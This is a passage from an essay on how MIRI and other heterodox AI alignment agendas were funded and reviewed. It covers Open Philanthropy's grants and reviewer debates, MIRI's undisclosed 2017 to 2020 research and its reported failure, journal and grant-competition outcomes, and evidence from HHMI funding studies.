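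The review also provides some evidence against the stronger prediction. Fallenstein and Kumar's outside reviewer recognised good work without a long conversation with MIRI, while Dewey had many such conversations and still was not convinced. Soares later took much of the blame for that. He had tried to answer Dewey's questions about which specific failure each piece of theory would prevent, although MIRI mostly did not choose its problems that way. When Dewey wrote down his understanding midway through the process, Soares discovered that many of the ideas had not come across at all.

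MIRI's work could still be tested in the long run by whether other researchers built on it. Soares hoped that a track record of solving problems, or failing to, would make it easier to judge over time. A funder deciding in 2016 could not wait for that, so MIRI was in effect asking for trust.

### Why the grant was $500,000

Open Philanthropy thought it could justify giving MIRI anything from nothing to $1.5 million a year, the top figure being enough to pay for four to six more researchers. It chose $500,000 mainly because it thought the sum would accurately signal its attitude toward MIRI, and because it expected to give similar amounts to strong, but not the very strongest, academic grantees. MIRI was spending about $2 million a year and had at least $2.4 million in reserve, so it would have survived without the grant.

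Open Philanthropy's first reason was that it doubted its own review. MIRI had worked on the risks of advanced AI for many years when few others did, and few people were clearly qualified to judge its work. Christiano had thought about the relevant topics for longer than the other advisors and tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work. Open Philanthropy thought he might understand it better.

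Open Philanthropy also valued MIRI because its researchers were unusually pessimistic about making AI safe, and it wanted somebody in the field to concentrate on how standard approaches could go wrong. Other funders were unlikely to pay for this. A grant would bring more technical people into the field, generally without drawing them away from the leading AI laboratories.

Some of the money rewarded MIRI's past work. Since 2001, MIRI had been writing in depth about how to give AI systems the right values, and the advisors and decision-makers broadly agreed it should get some support for that. It had also helped start or support other organisations that Open Philanthropy funded. MIRI's senior staff had spent a lot of time on the review, and Open Philanthropy wanted to compensate them with what it called a participation grant, though such a grant would have justified only part of the sum.

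Open Philanthropy also trusted the people at MIRI. It thought MIRI shared its values and had done good in the past that nobody could have predicted, so it might do so again. Karnofsky, one of the three decision-makers, wrote in *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years* that he had revised his opinions of AI risk, of the people and ideas associated with effective altruism, and of how much metrics and feedback loops should count when judging an idea.

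Open Philanthropy also hoped the research would improve, since some of MIRI's staff had just begun a second agenda closer to machine learning. It had reservations about MIRI itself as well as the papers. MIRI had little practical experience of machine learning, and Open Philanthropy believed MIRI's undiplomatic manner had often made mainstream researchers more dismissive of the whole subject.

A funder who relied only on the reviews would probably have given MIRI nothing for agent foundations. Doubts about the reviewers are a reason to give their verdict less weight, and MIRI's past services would have earned it the same reward even if it had been about to work on something else. The poor verdict still reduced MIRI's funding by about $1 million a year.

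### Dewey's argument against highly reliable agent design

Open Philanthropy had promised to publish more detail about its assessment. In 2017, before it renewed the grant, Dewey set out his own view on a public forum and warned that some of it was probably mistaken. He reconstructed MIRI's case as follows. Advanced AI will have a huge impact, and people will be unable to intervene in many plausible systems once those systems are capable enough. Designers who lack a satisfying account of how an AI system should reason and make decisions will make many mistakes. Even minor mistakes are likely to be catastrophic, so designers need such an account first.

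Dewey agreed that existing theories of ideal reasoning were unsatisfying and that people should be very worried about an advanced system that nobody could describe well enough to trust. He doubted that MIRI's kind of theory would make such a description possible. He estimated about a 20% chance that a mature version of the theory would significantly help if researchers did little other alignment work, and about 10% once he considered the alternatives.

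He knew of no case where a complete set of axioms for an AI system had helped anyone design one or fix its problems. The closest example was AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a learning agent with unlimited computing power. Two very accomplished machine learning researchers had told him that it inspired their work, but he considered that a much weaker benefit than the one MIRI promised.

He also thought that a really promising theory would have won over more AI researchers. He took seriously the possibility that they had overlooked it because MIRI was outside academia and wrote in an unfamiliar style. He believed something like this had happened to MIRI's work on decision theory, which he considered good philosophy even though few philosophers had taken it up. But he knew a few philosophers who had studied that work carefully and thought well of it, and he knew no AI researchers in a similar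 position. He did not think the 2016 reviewers were simply prejudiced, because they had mostly summarised MIRI's aims accurately and had praised one paper. AI researchers had also taken up other problems MIRI had proposed, such as how to keep a system open to correction.

Finally, Dewey preferred Christiano's idea of training AI systems directly to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve. This suited existing machine learning, and he thought it would be less vulnerable to unforeseen problems. He was about 75% confident that this kind of research was more promising than MIRI's.

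Dewey's 10% estimate partly reflected his trust in MIRI's staff. He wrote that they were thoughtful and had a good track record on AI risk, and that their optimism was an extremely important factor for him. He thought 1% would be too low an estimate of the chance that they were closer to the truth. His 10% was enough to make him want some of this work to continue, since hardly anyone else would pay for it, but he was ambivalent about paying MIRI to expand it.

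Soares replied in the comments that Dewey's summary was decent but exaggerated the danger of small errors. He did not expect advanced AI software to be free of bugs, but he worried about early design choices that look minor and are hard to undo. He compared them to the way the C programming language marks the end of a piece of text, which still causes security holes decades later. He also rejected the idea that each of MIRI's problems matched a particular disaster. He argued that any system that reasons about the physical world has to cope with logical uncertainty, so understanding it should help with many kinds of failure.

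Wei Dai, whom one advisor had tentatively credited with starting MIRI's interest in logical uncertainty, suspected that Christiano's approach looked better than MIRI's only because fewer people had criticised it. Christiano accepted the basic point but answered that his proposals were more concrete and therefore easier to attack, and that many of their problems would also arise in MIRI's approach. Although Christiano was the only person arguing for his work, Dewey thought those arguments were more solid than the ones for MIRI's.

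Dai also criticised the choice of reviewers. All four advisors either had a machine learning background or favoured a machine learning approach to alignment. When Open Philanthropy made a grant to OpenAI, it did not seem to have consulted anyone similarly inclined to be critical, and two of the same advisors worked there. Another commenter replied that Christiano had started out on MIRI's approach and probably knew it better than anyone outside the organisation. This is a better answer to the concern that the advisors didn't understand MIRI's approach than to the concern that they were one-sided. The LTFF later had the opposite problem, because its referees mostly shared the applicants' assumptions.

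### One enthusiastic reviewer and $3.75 million

In 2016 Open Philanthropy planned a deeper reassessment after two years. It said a renewal then would probably require a stronger and more easily evaluated case for the research, impressive results from the machine learning agenda, or some other new success. In October 2017, before the two years were up, it recommended $3.75 million over three years, intended to cover about half of MIRI's budget. MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) called this by far the largest contribution MIRI had ever received. At $1.25 million a year, the grant was not far below the sum Open Philanthropy had refused the year before.

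The main new evidence was one very positive review of logical induction. Open Philanthropy did not name the reviewer, but described a machine learning researcher who was interested in AI safety and was considered outstanding by the field generally and by at least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisors. It had previously found nobody with comparable credentials who was as excited about MIRI's technical work. It was also less worried about seeming to endorse MIRI too strongly, because it had by then made several other grants in AI safety.

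On balance, the advisors' opinions still left Open Philanthropy sceptical that the research was valuable, but it had become more confident in a weaker claim, that the work had a "nontrivial chance" of turning out to be extremely valuable. This distinction is sensible for a funder looking for rare successes, since one outstanding reader who sees promise in a piece of work may be more informative than several who are unimpressed.

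Relying on one favorable review is also risky, because a funder that consults enough brilliant people will probably find one who likes almost any clever piece of mathematics. Open Philanthropy seems to have been aware of this, since it wrote that it would not generally make such a grant to any laboratory because of one review. The review counted for so much because Open Philanthropy already thought highly of MIRI's staff, values and history. Neither the review nor this trust would have been enough alone. In 2019 Open Philanthropy granted MIRI another $2,652,500 over two years, and saw the basic pros and cons much as before.

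The enthusiastic review also weakens part of the 2016 criticism. Logical induction grew out of the two papers that the outside reviewers had liked least, so Soares was right that they were steps towards something better. The reviewers could not see this from the papers, and one wrote that the methods in "Asymptotic Convergence" were unlikely to lead to significant future work. This is a reason to trust researchers about the direction of their own work over a year or two, but it does not settle whether logical induction helps with alignment, which was the advisors' larger doubt.

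### If transformative AI came from deep learning

The advisors agreed most strongly that MIRI's work was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning led within 20 years to transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution. Deep learning trains large neural networks on data, and it produces systems whose reasoning nobody has designed step by step. One advisor wrote that the HOL paper could matter if future systems reasoned by rules and proofs, which would make them very different from those the field was then heading towards.

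The 20 years end in 2036. Halfway through, in late 2026, the part of the condition about method looks close to settled, since all the leading AI systems rely on deep learning. These systems already do long and difficult work in software and research with little help. People still disagree about when to call AI transformative, but a date before 2036 now looks much more likely than it did in 2016. AI has largely developed in the way the advisors expected would make MIRI's theory least useful.

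That does not show that they were right about the theory, since they could have been right about which kind of AI was coming but wrong about what would help make it safe. Soares did not dispute that, by default, people would have little principled understanding of how the first smarter-than-human systems reason. But he thought he was more pessimistic than the advisors about aligning such systems without that understanding, and more hopeful that basic research could change which kind of AI came first.

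Soares's hope has not been met so far, because the field has kept to deep learning and scaled it up. His pessimism about aligning deep learning systems may still prove correct, since developers cannot yet reliably align or monitor their most capable models. But that alone would not be enough to justify work on agent foundations, because MIRI's theory would still have to apply to those systems or lead developers to build something else.

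## MIRI's undisclosed research from 2017 to 2020

In 2017, the year of Open Philanthropy's $3.75 million grant, MIRI began a new research programme and published almost none of its technical content. Unlike the 2016 reviewers, who had papers to read, donors to the new programme had only a general description of its aims, MIRI's earlier work and a yearly comment on its progress.

### What MIRI was looking for

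Nearly all modern AI systems learn by gradient descent. Software measures the error in a neural network's answers, slightly adjusts the network's internal numbers to reduce it, and repeats this a vast number of times. In *2018 Update*, Soares (2018) wrote that MIRI wanted entirely new foundations for optimisation that would let people understand and direct a system from the start. These had to apply as broadly as gradient descent, but not be as fast or as easy to use. MIRI was also looking for ways to make parts of a system's thinking transparent, and writing software to experiment with deeper alignment problems than anyone had yet put into a program.

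The ideas came from Soares, Yudkowsky and Benja Fallenstein, who had started a forerunner of the work about three years earlier. MIRI's researchers wrote much of the code in Haskell, a programming language closely tied to mathematical logic. Agent foundations had required an unusual kind of mathematician, but Soares thought good engineers could contribute to the new work, so MIRI set out to hire ten more researchers by the end of 2019.

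Soares called the aim "deconfusion", by which he meant learning to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. His example was infinity. A ten-year-old who wonders what happens if you subtract infinity from both sides of an equation is confused, and so were the best mathematicians of 1700. A student today can learn the concepts that later mathematicians worked out.

Progress of this kind is hard to show to outsiders. Soares acknowledged that the evidence for it was mostly abstract arguments, with only weak support from working demonstrations. He also wrote that anyone not excited by logical induction would probably not be excited by the new work. Donors could therefore extrapolate from MIRI's published research, but experts had disagreed about the value of that research.

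### Why MIRI stopped publishing by default

In November 2018 Soares announced that MIRI would keep most new results private unless somebody explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit. One reason was that the results might speed up AI development, and MIRI could not tell in advance whether they would. Soares said MIRI should spread its discoveries widely if they were like interval arithmetic, which limits the error in a calculation by replacing each number with a lower and an upper bound, but does not make the calculation any faster. But publishing them could do harm if they were more like probability theory, which cannot recognise a cat in a photograph but was central to the discovery of the machine learning methods that can.

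MIRI's researchers also reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone had agreed not to share anything. Without such an agreement, they tended to avoid ideas they had not yet checked for dangers. Soares added that writing up half-formed ideas took time and helped few people, and that he kept meeting readers of MIRI's papers who had badly misunderstood why the research was being done.

He acknowledged that the policy would make it harder for MIRI to recruit and assess researchers, reduce the useful criticism it got from outside, and give prospective donors less to judge. These drawbacks had kept MIRI from adopting the policy years earlier. It seemed workable in 2018 partly because money was no longer so scarce, so the trust of earlier donors had helped make the secrecy possible.

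Bensinger (2018) shared the announcement on the forum LessWrong in *On MIRI's new research directions*, and it got a mixed reception. Ben Pace thought the policy was quite sensible for research but very bad for building up a field. Turner, then working towards his dissertation, thought it would be frustrating to duplicate insights that MIRI already had. Charlie Steiner questioned the central idea of the research, because he thought any kind of model able to classify pictures of cats would be very complicated. Critics could hardly be more specific without seeing the work.

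### What donors could still see

MIRI continued to publish some agent foundations research. In its review of 2018, MIRI compared the year's public results with predictions that Scott Garrabrant, who led that research, had made a year earlier. On his scale, 1 meant limited progress, 2 meant weak-to-modest progress, and 3 meant modest progress.

| Area | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Decision theory | 3 | 2 |
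| How an agent can model a world that contains it | 3 | 1 |
| How to delegate reliably to another agent | 2 | 1 |
| How to keep a system's parts from working at cross purposes | 2 | 2 |
| Other | 2 | 2 |

Few charities publish scores like these, but MIRI's were a poor guide to its work as a whole, because more of the research had stayed private than Garrabrant expected when he made his predictions. MIRI warned readers not to treat the scores as a measure of its overall progress. It made no new predictions for 2019 because it could not foresee what it would disclose.

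Donors learned very little about the private work. MIRI called its progress in 2018 "steady and significant", though much slower than it would have liked. In December 2019 it again called its progress steady but was disappointed with the concrete results. Soares also wrote that he had solved the original version of the tiling agents problem, which Fallenstein and Kumar's paper on self-updating programs had addressed. He said a paper on his solution would be out soon, "Or, at least, eventually", and MIRI's review of 2018 still listed it as forthcoming.

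Outsiders could also see whom MIRI hired, including the well-known Haskell developer Edward Kmett, and how fast it was growing. Its spending rose from about $3.75 million in 2018 to just over $7.4 million in 2020. These figures show that MIRI was confident in the programme, but they do not show whether that confidence was justified.

### Who paid, and how Open Philanthropy set the amounts

MIRI had plenty of money when the programme began. According to *MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update* (2017), that year's fundraiser passed its third and final target. In 2018 MIRI's income fell by 12% to just over $5.1 million, including $1.02 million from an anonymous investor in the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Secrecy probably does not explain the fall, since MIRI announced its secrecy policy only in late November. Donations in cryptocurrency dropped by $1.2 million, more than the total fall in income.

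The fundraiser that opened four days after the announcement is a better test of whether individual donors would fund research they could not read. It raised $946,981 from 345 donors, well above its first target of $500,000 but short of its second, $1.2 million (MIRI, 2018).

Open Philanthropy gave much more. Its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019) records a grant of $2,652,500 over two years, including money added that November. In 2020 Open Philanthropy recommended another $7,703,750, also over two years. MIRI calculated that it would receive $4.38 million a year from the two grants, about 60% of its expected budget for 2020 and 2021. That annual amount was almost three times the most Open Philanthropy had thought it could justify in 2016.

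Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, was going to pay $1.46 million of the 2020 grant. Open Philanthropy later ended its partnership with him, and other funders covered his share. MIRI also received $300,000 from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, half of what it had expected, and $100,000 from the LTFF. MIRI reported $903,000 in support from SFF in 2020, and in December it announced an SFF award of $563,000.

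Open Philanthropy based the amounts of its two grants on votes by its Committee for Effective Altruism Support, a small group of staff and trusted outside advisors. Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* (2019) explains that members read material submitted by several organisations and met to discuss the organisations. Each member then voted on how to divide a fixed budget, with the option of saving some of it for later, and Open Philanthropy averaged the votes.

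Suppose five members want to give an organisation $0, $1 million, $2 million, $3 million and $9 million. Averaging these amounts gives a grant of $3 million. The grant would be $2 million if a majority had to support every dollar, and zero if everyone had to agree. Averaging therefore gives an enthusiast considerable influence and prevents a sceptic from vetoing the grant. Open Philanthropy chose averaging over majority or consensus decisions to leave room for individual judgement. It also hoped that a group would be less idiosyncratic than a single officer and would hold each organisation to account at more points.

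Open Philanthropy admitted that it was providing less oversight and vetting than it wanted to. It also believed that individual donors sometimes overestimated how deeply it had investigated these organisations. This mattered for MIRI because a donor who could not read its research might reasonably have taken a $7.7 million grant as a sign that someone else had read it.

The published reasons for the two grants do not support that assumption. Both times, Open Philanthropy wrote that it saw the basic pros and cons much as before and that the committee had set the amount. It did not report that any member had seen the private work. Its last substantial new evidence was the enthusiastic 2017 review of logical induction, a result MIRI had published before the new programme began. Open Philanthropy discontinued the committee in February 2022.

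### A donor who stopped giving

One donor explained in public why he would not pay for research he could not read. Ben Hoskin, who writes on forums as Larks, compared AI safety organisations every December to help other donors choose between them. He had once been a summer fellow at MIRI, had friends there and had given it money consistently for many years. In 2018 he stopped, mainly because of the new policy, though he also mentioned MIRI's large budget and reserves. (He published his decisions in a simple cipher so that readers could reach their own conclusions first.)

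Larks accepted that some safety research might have to be secret, and that donors who insisted on seeing results could push researchers into revealing dangerous ideas. But he argued that if donors paid anyone who told them the work was important and had to be secret, charlatans would exploit them. An organisation might also publish nothing because it had failed to produce anything, or because its researchers enjoyed believing they had exciting secrets. By 2019 he had added that clever, reclusive teams have often spent years on pointless work.

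He considered several solutions. Donors could rely on secretive researchers whose moral code they understood and trusted completely, but he did not think the staff of MIRI, or of many other organisations, met that standard. Major donors could read the private research and vouch for it to everyone else, but if MIRI had such an arrangement, it had not told him. He also wondered whether employees might leak news of wrongdoing without revealing dangerous ideas.

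Larks also objected to trust-based funding more generally. He wrote in 2019 that many funders around San Francisco seemed to believe that finding someone brilliant who "gets it" mattered most. He saw some merit in this but, having worked in institutional investment, gave more weight to past results. He worried that this approach favoured skilled talkers and people the funders knew socially. In 2018 he planned to start paying individual researchers after they had done useful work. A year later he planned to give to the LTFF, because it could find small projects that he could not. The LTFF then made its $100,000 grant to MIRI, so some of his money may have gone to MIRI.

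A researcher whose work MIRI funded replied that donors could judge an organisation by its public output even if some of its work was private. A donor who did this would support MIRI only if the published work was worth the whole budget, including the money spent on the secret programme. Larks seems to have reasoned similarly. When he reviewed MIRI again in 2021, the programme's failure hardly changed his opinion, because he had never given MIRI much credit for it.

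### The failure and two ways to read it

In December 2020 MIRI (2020) published a statement by Soares that the project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". He meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. Soares did not know whether the cause was MIRI's poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the underlying theory. Progress had also been too slow, given how soon he thought very powerful AI might arrive. Some staff left, others tried to rescue parts of the work, and MIRI held no fundraiser that winter because it had no firm plans to present to donors.

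Secrecy may have deprived MIRI of criticism that could have saved it time. The programme ran for about three years, and a type theorist or machine learning researcher with access to the details might have found a flaw in the first year. Soares had predicted that MIRI would get less useful feedback. This explanation is most plausible if the theory was wrong. Outsiders could have helped less with poor execution, and little if the problem was too hard.

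MIRI also might not have received much criticism, or acted on it, if it had published everything. One of Larks's commenters pointed out that few outsiders had checked MIRI's work when it was open. Christiano and Dai had engaged with it and did not see why it would succeed, but MIRI had carried on. Secrecy probably deprived MIRI of some useful criticism, but nobody outside MIRI can tell whether that criticism would have changed the result.

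The other reading is that MIRI's leaders earned trust by reporting the failure themselves, since nobody outside could have contradicted them if they had claimed steady progress. Larks had given little weight to MIRI's reports because he thought organisations' accounts of themselves differed mostly because some were keener to sell themselves than others. That is a good reason to discount optimistic reports, but it hardly applies when an organisation tells its donors that its main project has failed.

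The admission was less risky than it might look, though, because MIRI already had Open Philanthropy's money for the following year and outsiders would have noticed the staff leaving. By Larks's estimate, MIRI had about $30 million in cash and pledges a year later, thanks to some large cryptocurrency donations. Even so, Soares could have called the decision a change of direction, but he described it much more bluntly. Donors had good reason to trust what he told them about the work, but trust-based funding also depends on research judgement, and his honesty was much weaker evidence of that.

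Reviewers judging the programme as a project in 2018 would presumably have refused to fund it, since they would have had nothing to review. This would have saved money, but they would have done the same if the research had been about to succeed. It is also unclear how much they would have saved, because Open Philanthropy's grants were for general support and also paid for workshops, internships and the public agent foundations work, which continued until that team ended in 2024.

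A funder who backs long shots expects most of them to fail, so one failure is little evidence of whether the funder judges researchers well. Only a count of successes and failures across many grants could show that. Secrecy makes even that count less useful, because a funder who does not know which of Soares's three explanations is right cannot tell whether to look next time for better managers, an easier problem or a different theory.

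## How the work fared with journals, conferences and open grant competitions

Nobody outside MIRI could review its undisclosed programme, but researchers submitted other work from the heterodox agendas to journals and conferences, where referees had no particular reason to trust them. Some also entered open grant competitions. The outcomes partly test the claim that ordinary review would have rejected this work.

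### Papers that passed review

The paper by Fallenstein and Kumar that did best in the 2016 review had already appeared at a conference on proof-checking software. Open Philanthropy listed "Inductive Coherence" and "Asymptotic Convergence", which did worse, only as preprints. Kosoy's draft on optimal predictors had divided the 2016 reviewers. She revised it with Alexander Appel, and MIRI reported its publication in a logic journal in 2020. Andrew Critch first wrote up his result on Löb's theorem, which concerns what a logical system can prove about its own proofs, while he was at MIRI. A leading logic journal published it in 2019, and MIRI announced it the following year.

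*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) presented MIRI's decision theory in a philosophy journal. MIRI released its work on logical induction as a long preprint in 2016, and a short version appeared at a conference in 2017. Turner and his co-authors presented their theorems on power-seeking at one of the main machine learning conferences.

Kosoy's recent papers are about a learner that makes repeated choices and knows only part of how the world will respond. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2025) develops work from her master's thesis. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) generalises an existing theory of such choices, and *Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) appeared at the same conference a year later.

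| Work | Venue | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Fallenstein and Kumar on self-reference in proof software | Interactive Theorem Proving | 2015 |
| Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein on agents that predict each other | Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence | 2016 |
| Garrabrant and colleagues on logical induction (short version) | Theoretical Aspects of Rationality and Knowledge | 2017 |
| Critch on Löb's theorem | *Journal of Symbolic Logic* | 2019 |
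| Levinstein and Soares on decision theory | *Journal of Philosophy* | 2020 |
| Kosoy and Appel on optimal estimators | *Journal of Applied Logics* | 2020 |
| Turner and colleagues on power-seeking | NeurIPS | 2021 |
| Kosoy on imprecise bandits | *Journal of Machine Learning Research* | 2025 |
| Appel and Kosoy on robust decisions | Conference on Learning Theory | 2025 |
| *Ambiguous Online Learning* | Conference on Learning Theory | 2026 |

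Natural abstractions and shard theory have much thinner records. Wentworth has published mainly on forums, and shard theory began as a series of forum essays. Turner proved his power-seeking theorems before he worked on shard theory. He also co-wrote a 2024 conference paper on steering language models, but steering can work whether or not shard theory is true.

Referees can accept such a paper without endorsing the agenda behind it. Kosoy and Pathak (2026) motivate *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* by suggesting that better learning algorithms may be crucial for alignment, citing Kosoy's 2018 forum post. The rest of the paper is about which learning problems a computer can solve efficiently.

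Trust-based funders want theorems partly as evidence of a researcher's ability, and that evidence may also be weaker now than it was in 2020. Kosoy and Pathak chose their problem and proved most of an earlier version of their main result themselves, then gave their notes to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which improved the result.

Most of this approval also came after the funding. In *Ambiguous Online Learning*, Kosoy acknowledged support from MIRI, Effective Ventures, the Survival and Flourishing Corporation and the British government's research agency ARIA. She and Appel introduced infra-Bayesianism, their framework for an agent whose hypotheses may not include the true world, in 2020, and the LTFF gave her $100,000 that November. Referees at the main learning theory venues accepted papers built on the framework in 2025, so a funder that required their approval first would have waited about five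 years.

### A rejection, and the ones nobody sees

One journal's rejection of MIRI's work is public because the referee, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, chose to explain it. In *Functional Decision Theory*, a preprint first posted in 2017, Yudkowsky and Soares argued that an agent should choose as if it were deciding what its decision procedure recommends wherever anyone runs or predicts that procedure. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz tested this on a case of blackmail, in which someone who is very good at predicting people demands $1 to keep a ruinous secret. Under the theory, the victim should refuse, because people who would refuse seldom get blackmailed. Schwarz thought refusing would be insane, since the blackmail had already happened.

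He conceded that neither side could prove this from neutral premises, and it was not why he turned the paper down. He wrote that published papers rarely convince him either. He expected a paper to make a significant point, be clearly written, place itself correctly in the existing literature and support its main claims with coherent arguments. He thought this one met only the first of these standards.

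Schwarz's main complaint was that Yudkowsky and Soares kept switching between asking what would happen if the victim refused and asking what would happen if the theory recommended refusing. To answer the second question, an agent may have to suppose that a mathematical function returns something it does not return. In ordinary mathematics anything follows from a falsehood, so unless the theory has some other rule for such suppositions, an agent could conclude that a box contains a million dollars, or even a round square. Yudkowsky and Soares had described this problem as open. Schwarz also doubted their claim that they could easily adapt a well-known theorem supporting a rival theory.

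Schwarz recommended another round of major revisions, and the editors rejected the paper because it had already been through one. But the *Journal of Philosophy* accepted Levinstein and Soares's paper, which argues that the same theory handles counterexamples to both of its main rivals. The theory itself was therefore publishable, and presentation and engagement with other philosophers' work seem to have mattered a great deal, as Schwarz said they should.

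A paper's acceptance does not mean that other researchers agree with it. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* describes a long-running split in which many people in the rationalist community take the theory very seriously but academic decision theorists do not.

Schwarz does not normally publish his referee reports, but he made an exception because Yudkowsky and Soares were well known outside academia. A less famous theorist's rejection would probably have stayed private. Accepted papers do not list the journals that rejected them. If each journal has a 25% chance of accepting a paper, an author willing to try four journals has about a 68% chance of publishing it, and readers will not see any earlier rejections. Researchers also choose what to submit, and presumably send the parts of an agenda that best fit an existing field. A list of ten accepted papers is therefore evidence that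 referees can approve of such work, but it is not enough to calculate a success rate.

### Open grant competitions

Grant competitions come closer to reviewing a whole agenda, because the judges must decide whether future work is worth paying for. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, ran the first large competition for AI safety research, funded mostly by Elon Musk. According to the institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*, 37 teams out of nearly 300 applicants won a total of about $7 million. Fallenstein won $250,000 for work at MIRI.

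That proposal covered much of agent foundations. Fallenstein planned to build simple models of agents that let their programmers correct them, and to study agents that are part of the world they reason about. The plan also included cooperation between agents and the problem of identifying, in a machine's model of the world, the things a goal refers to. Kumar won a separate grant for a narrower part of MIRI's agenda, implementing software models of agents that modify themselves. A large part of the agenda had therefore won funding through competitive review.

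AI experts reviewed the first-round applications, and a panel decided the awards at a meeting in June. Open Philanthropy contributed $1,186,000 so that the panel could fund every proposal it considered among the strongest. Open Philanthropy was pleased with the panel's decisions and thought they had not unduly favoured either mainstream academics or people already in AI safety. Dario Amodei helped it assess the first round, and a year later he was one of the four advisors in the much less favourable review of MIRI.

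Several differences help reconcile the two verdicts. The 2015 panel judged plans, while the 2016 reviewers judged results, three of them in completed papers and two still unpublished. Open Philanthropy had also hoped that the competition would support a wide range of approaches, since it thought nobody could yet know which would matter. The panel was also risking far less money. Spread over three years, Fallenstein's grant would have come to about $83,000 a year, or 5% of what MIRI spent in 2015, while Open Philanthropy was considering $1.5 million a year.

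MIRI may have had some advantages in 2015. Jaan Tallinn was a founder of the Future of Life Institute, which ran the competition, and some strong applicants from leading universities withdrew between rounds, possibly because the grants were small for the effort involved. But the organisers had told finalists that requests below $100,000 were more likely to succeed, and Fallenstein won $250,000.

Ten years later, the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project attracted many more applicants. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications, of which the institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60. The success rate was about 7%, well below the LTFF's. Funding for the project reached £27 million, and the institute's *The Alignment Project* lists grants of £50,000 to £1 million.

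The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* set five criteria: relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical usefulness, and whether the team and its budget were likely to deliver. The last criterion included the team's record, so even this review of projects relied partly on trust. Applicants first described the problem in at most 500 words, with a separate list of deliverables and dates. The shortlist was due one week after the deadline. Shortlisted teams then spent about four weeks improving their proposals with an expert from the institute's network before an independent panel assessed them.

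These rules did not exclude theory. Ben Van Roy, a professor at Stanford, won a grant for a mathematical model of how training could produce a dangerously misaligned system, according to Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*. But an independent researcher like Wentworth would have needed an organisation to apply through. Kosoy had money from ARIA, one of the project's backers, before the project opened.

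A competition's eligibility rules can also exclude an agenda before any reviewer reads about it. In an earlier open call, Open Philanthropy awarded $15.7 million for alignment research, but only to projects working with deep learning systems, so most agent foundations work would not have qualified.

Kosoy posted *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents* on Manifund, a website where researchers seek donations for their projects. She asked for about a year's costs to hire a third researcher for CORAL, her research group, but received no money or comments. No panel judged the request, and donors may have thought she had enough money, since she reported that the group had spent about $400,000 in the past year. Still, the result suggests that her agenda depended on funders who already knew her or had time to investigate it.

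For MIRI and Kosoy, the record mostly fits the idea that individual results passed review but whole agendas were seldom reviewed. Two expert panels did consider a large part of MIRI's agenda, and they disagreed. Grant reviewers would therefore probably have funded some of this work, but much less of it, and often years later. There is too little evidence to draw a conclusion about natural abstractions or shard theory.

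### Publishing on forums instead

Much of the work never went through peer review. MIRI named infra-Bayesianism and Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, a new way of describing agents, as its most interesting public research of 2020. Both appeared as series of forum posts.

Forums are faster than journals. The *Journal of Machine Learning Research* took eight months to publish Kosoy's 75-page paper, which is not slow for a journal, but a forum post can get replies the same day. Forums also reached the readers who mattered most to these researchers, including those whose replies helped Wentworth win his first grant.

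Writing for an academic discipline has drawbacks too. Schwarz expected Yudkowsky and Soares, who had already revised their paper once, to rewrite much of it in terms that decision theorists would recognise. The LTFF later paid $40,000 to turn finished blog posts on steering and maze-solving into papers. Habryka thought the academic form of Turner's theorems on power-seeking had misled readers.

Critics answer, with some justification, that researchers who stay on forums avoid correction by people who know the relevant field. In *On Functional Decision Theory (Wolfgang Schwarz)*, a LessWrong discussion of Schwarz's report, one reader declined to reply on his blog. Another later answered him point by point, but on LessWrong, where few academic philosophers would have read the reply. The gaps in the proof in "Asymptotic Convergence" came to light after Open Philanthropy recruited an outside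 academic to read the paper.

Contact with academics can also improve the work. In *Ambiguous Online Learning*, Kosoy thanked Shay Moran, a learning theorist, for suggesting she look into "apple tasting", a problem in which a learner gets feedback only on the items it accepts. He also suggested a proof method from a related area.

Forum readers criticise each other's work, sometimes at great length. They also discuss whether the research would help with alignment, as Dewey and Dai did about MIRI, while journal referees can ignore that question. But nobody on a forum has the job of checking a long proof or finding out whether a result is new. This was a problem for funders, including Habryka when he renewed Kosoy's grant in 2023. By 2025, referees had checked some of her mathematics.

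## What studies of science funding show about backing people instead of projects

Alignment funders have not tested trust-based funding against project review, and four agendas would be too few for a statistical comparison. Biomedical research provides much more evidence, since funders have made well over 100,000 grants and economists can count the papers and citations that followed. Economists have studied whether scientists do better work when a funder backs them instead of a plan, and whether reviewers give unusual proposals lower scores.

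### Howard Hughes investigators and scientists on ordinary grants

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large American charity, appoints biomedical scientists for several years at a time (five as of 2011), lets them change direction, and tolerates early failure. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) mostly pays for specified projects, and a scientist whose project goes badly may struggle to get the grant renewed. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011), in *Incentives and Creativity*, used this contrast to estimate how a funder's incentives affect the research it funds.

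HHMI chooses people who are already doing unusually well, so comparing them with average NIH grantees would be misleading. The three economists instead compared 73 HHMI investigators with scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes and then worked on ordinary grants. They gave more weight to the prizewinners who most resembled the HHMI investigators on measures such as career stage and earlier publications, and compared how each group's output changed after the HHMI appointments.

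An HHMI appointment is estimated to have raised a scientist's output of papers by 39%, and output of papers in the most-cited 1% by 96%. The investigators also had more failures, publishing 35% more papers that were cited less than their least-cited paper from before the appointment, after adjusting for the papers' age.

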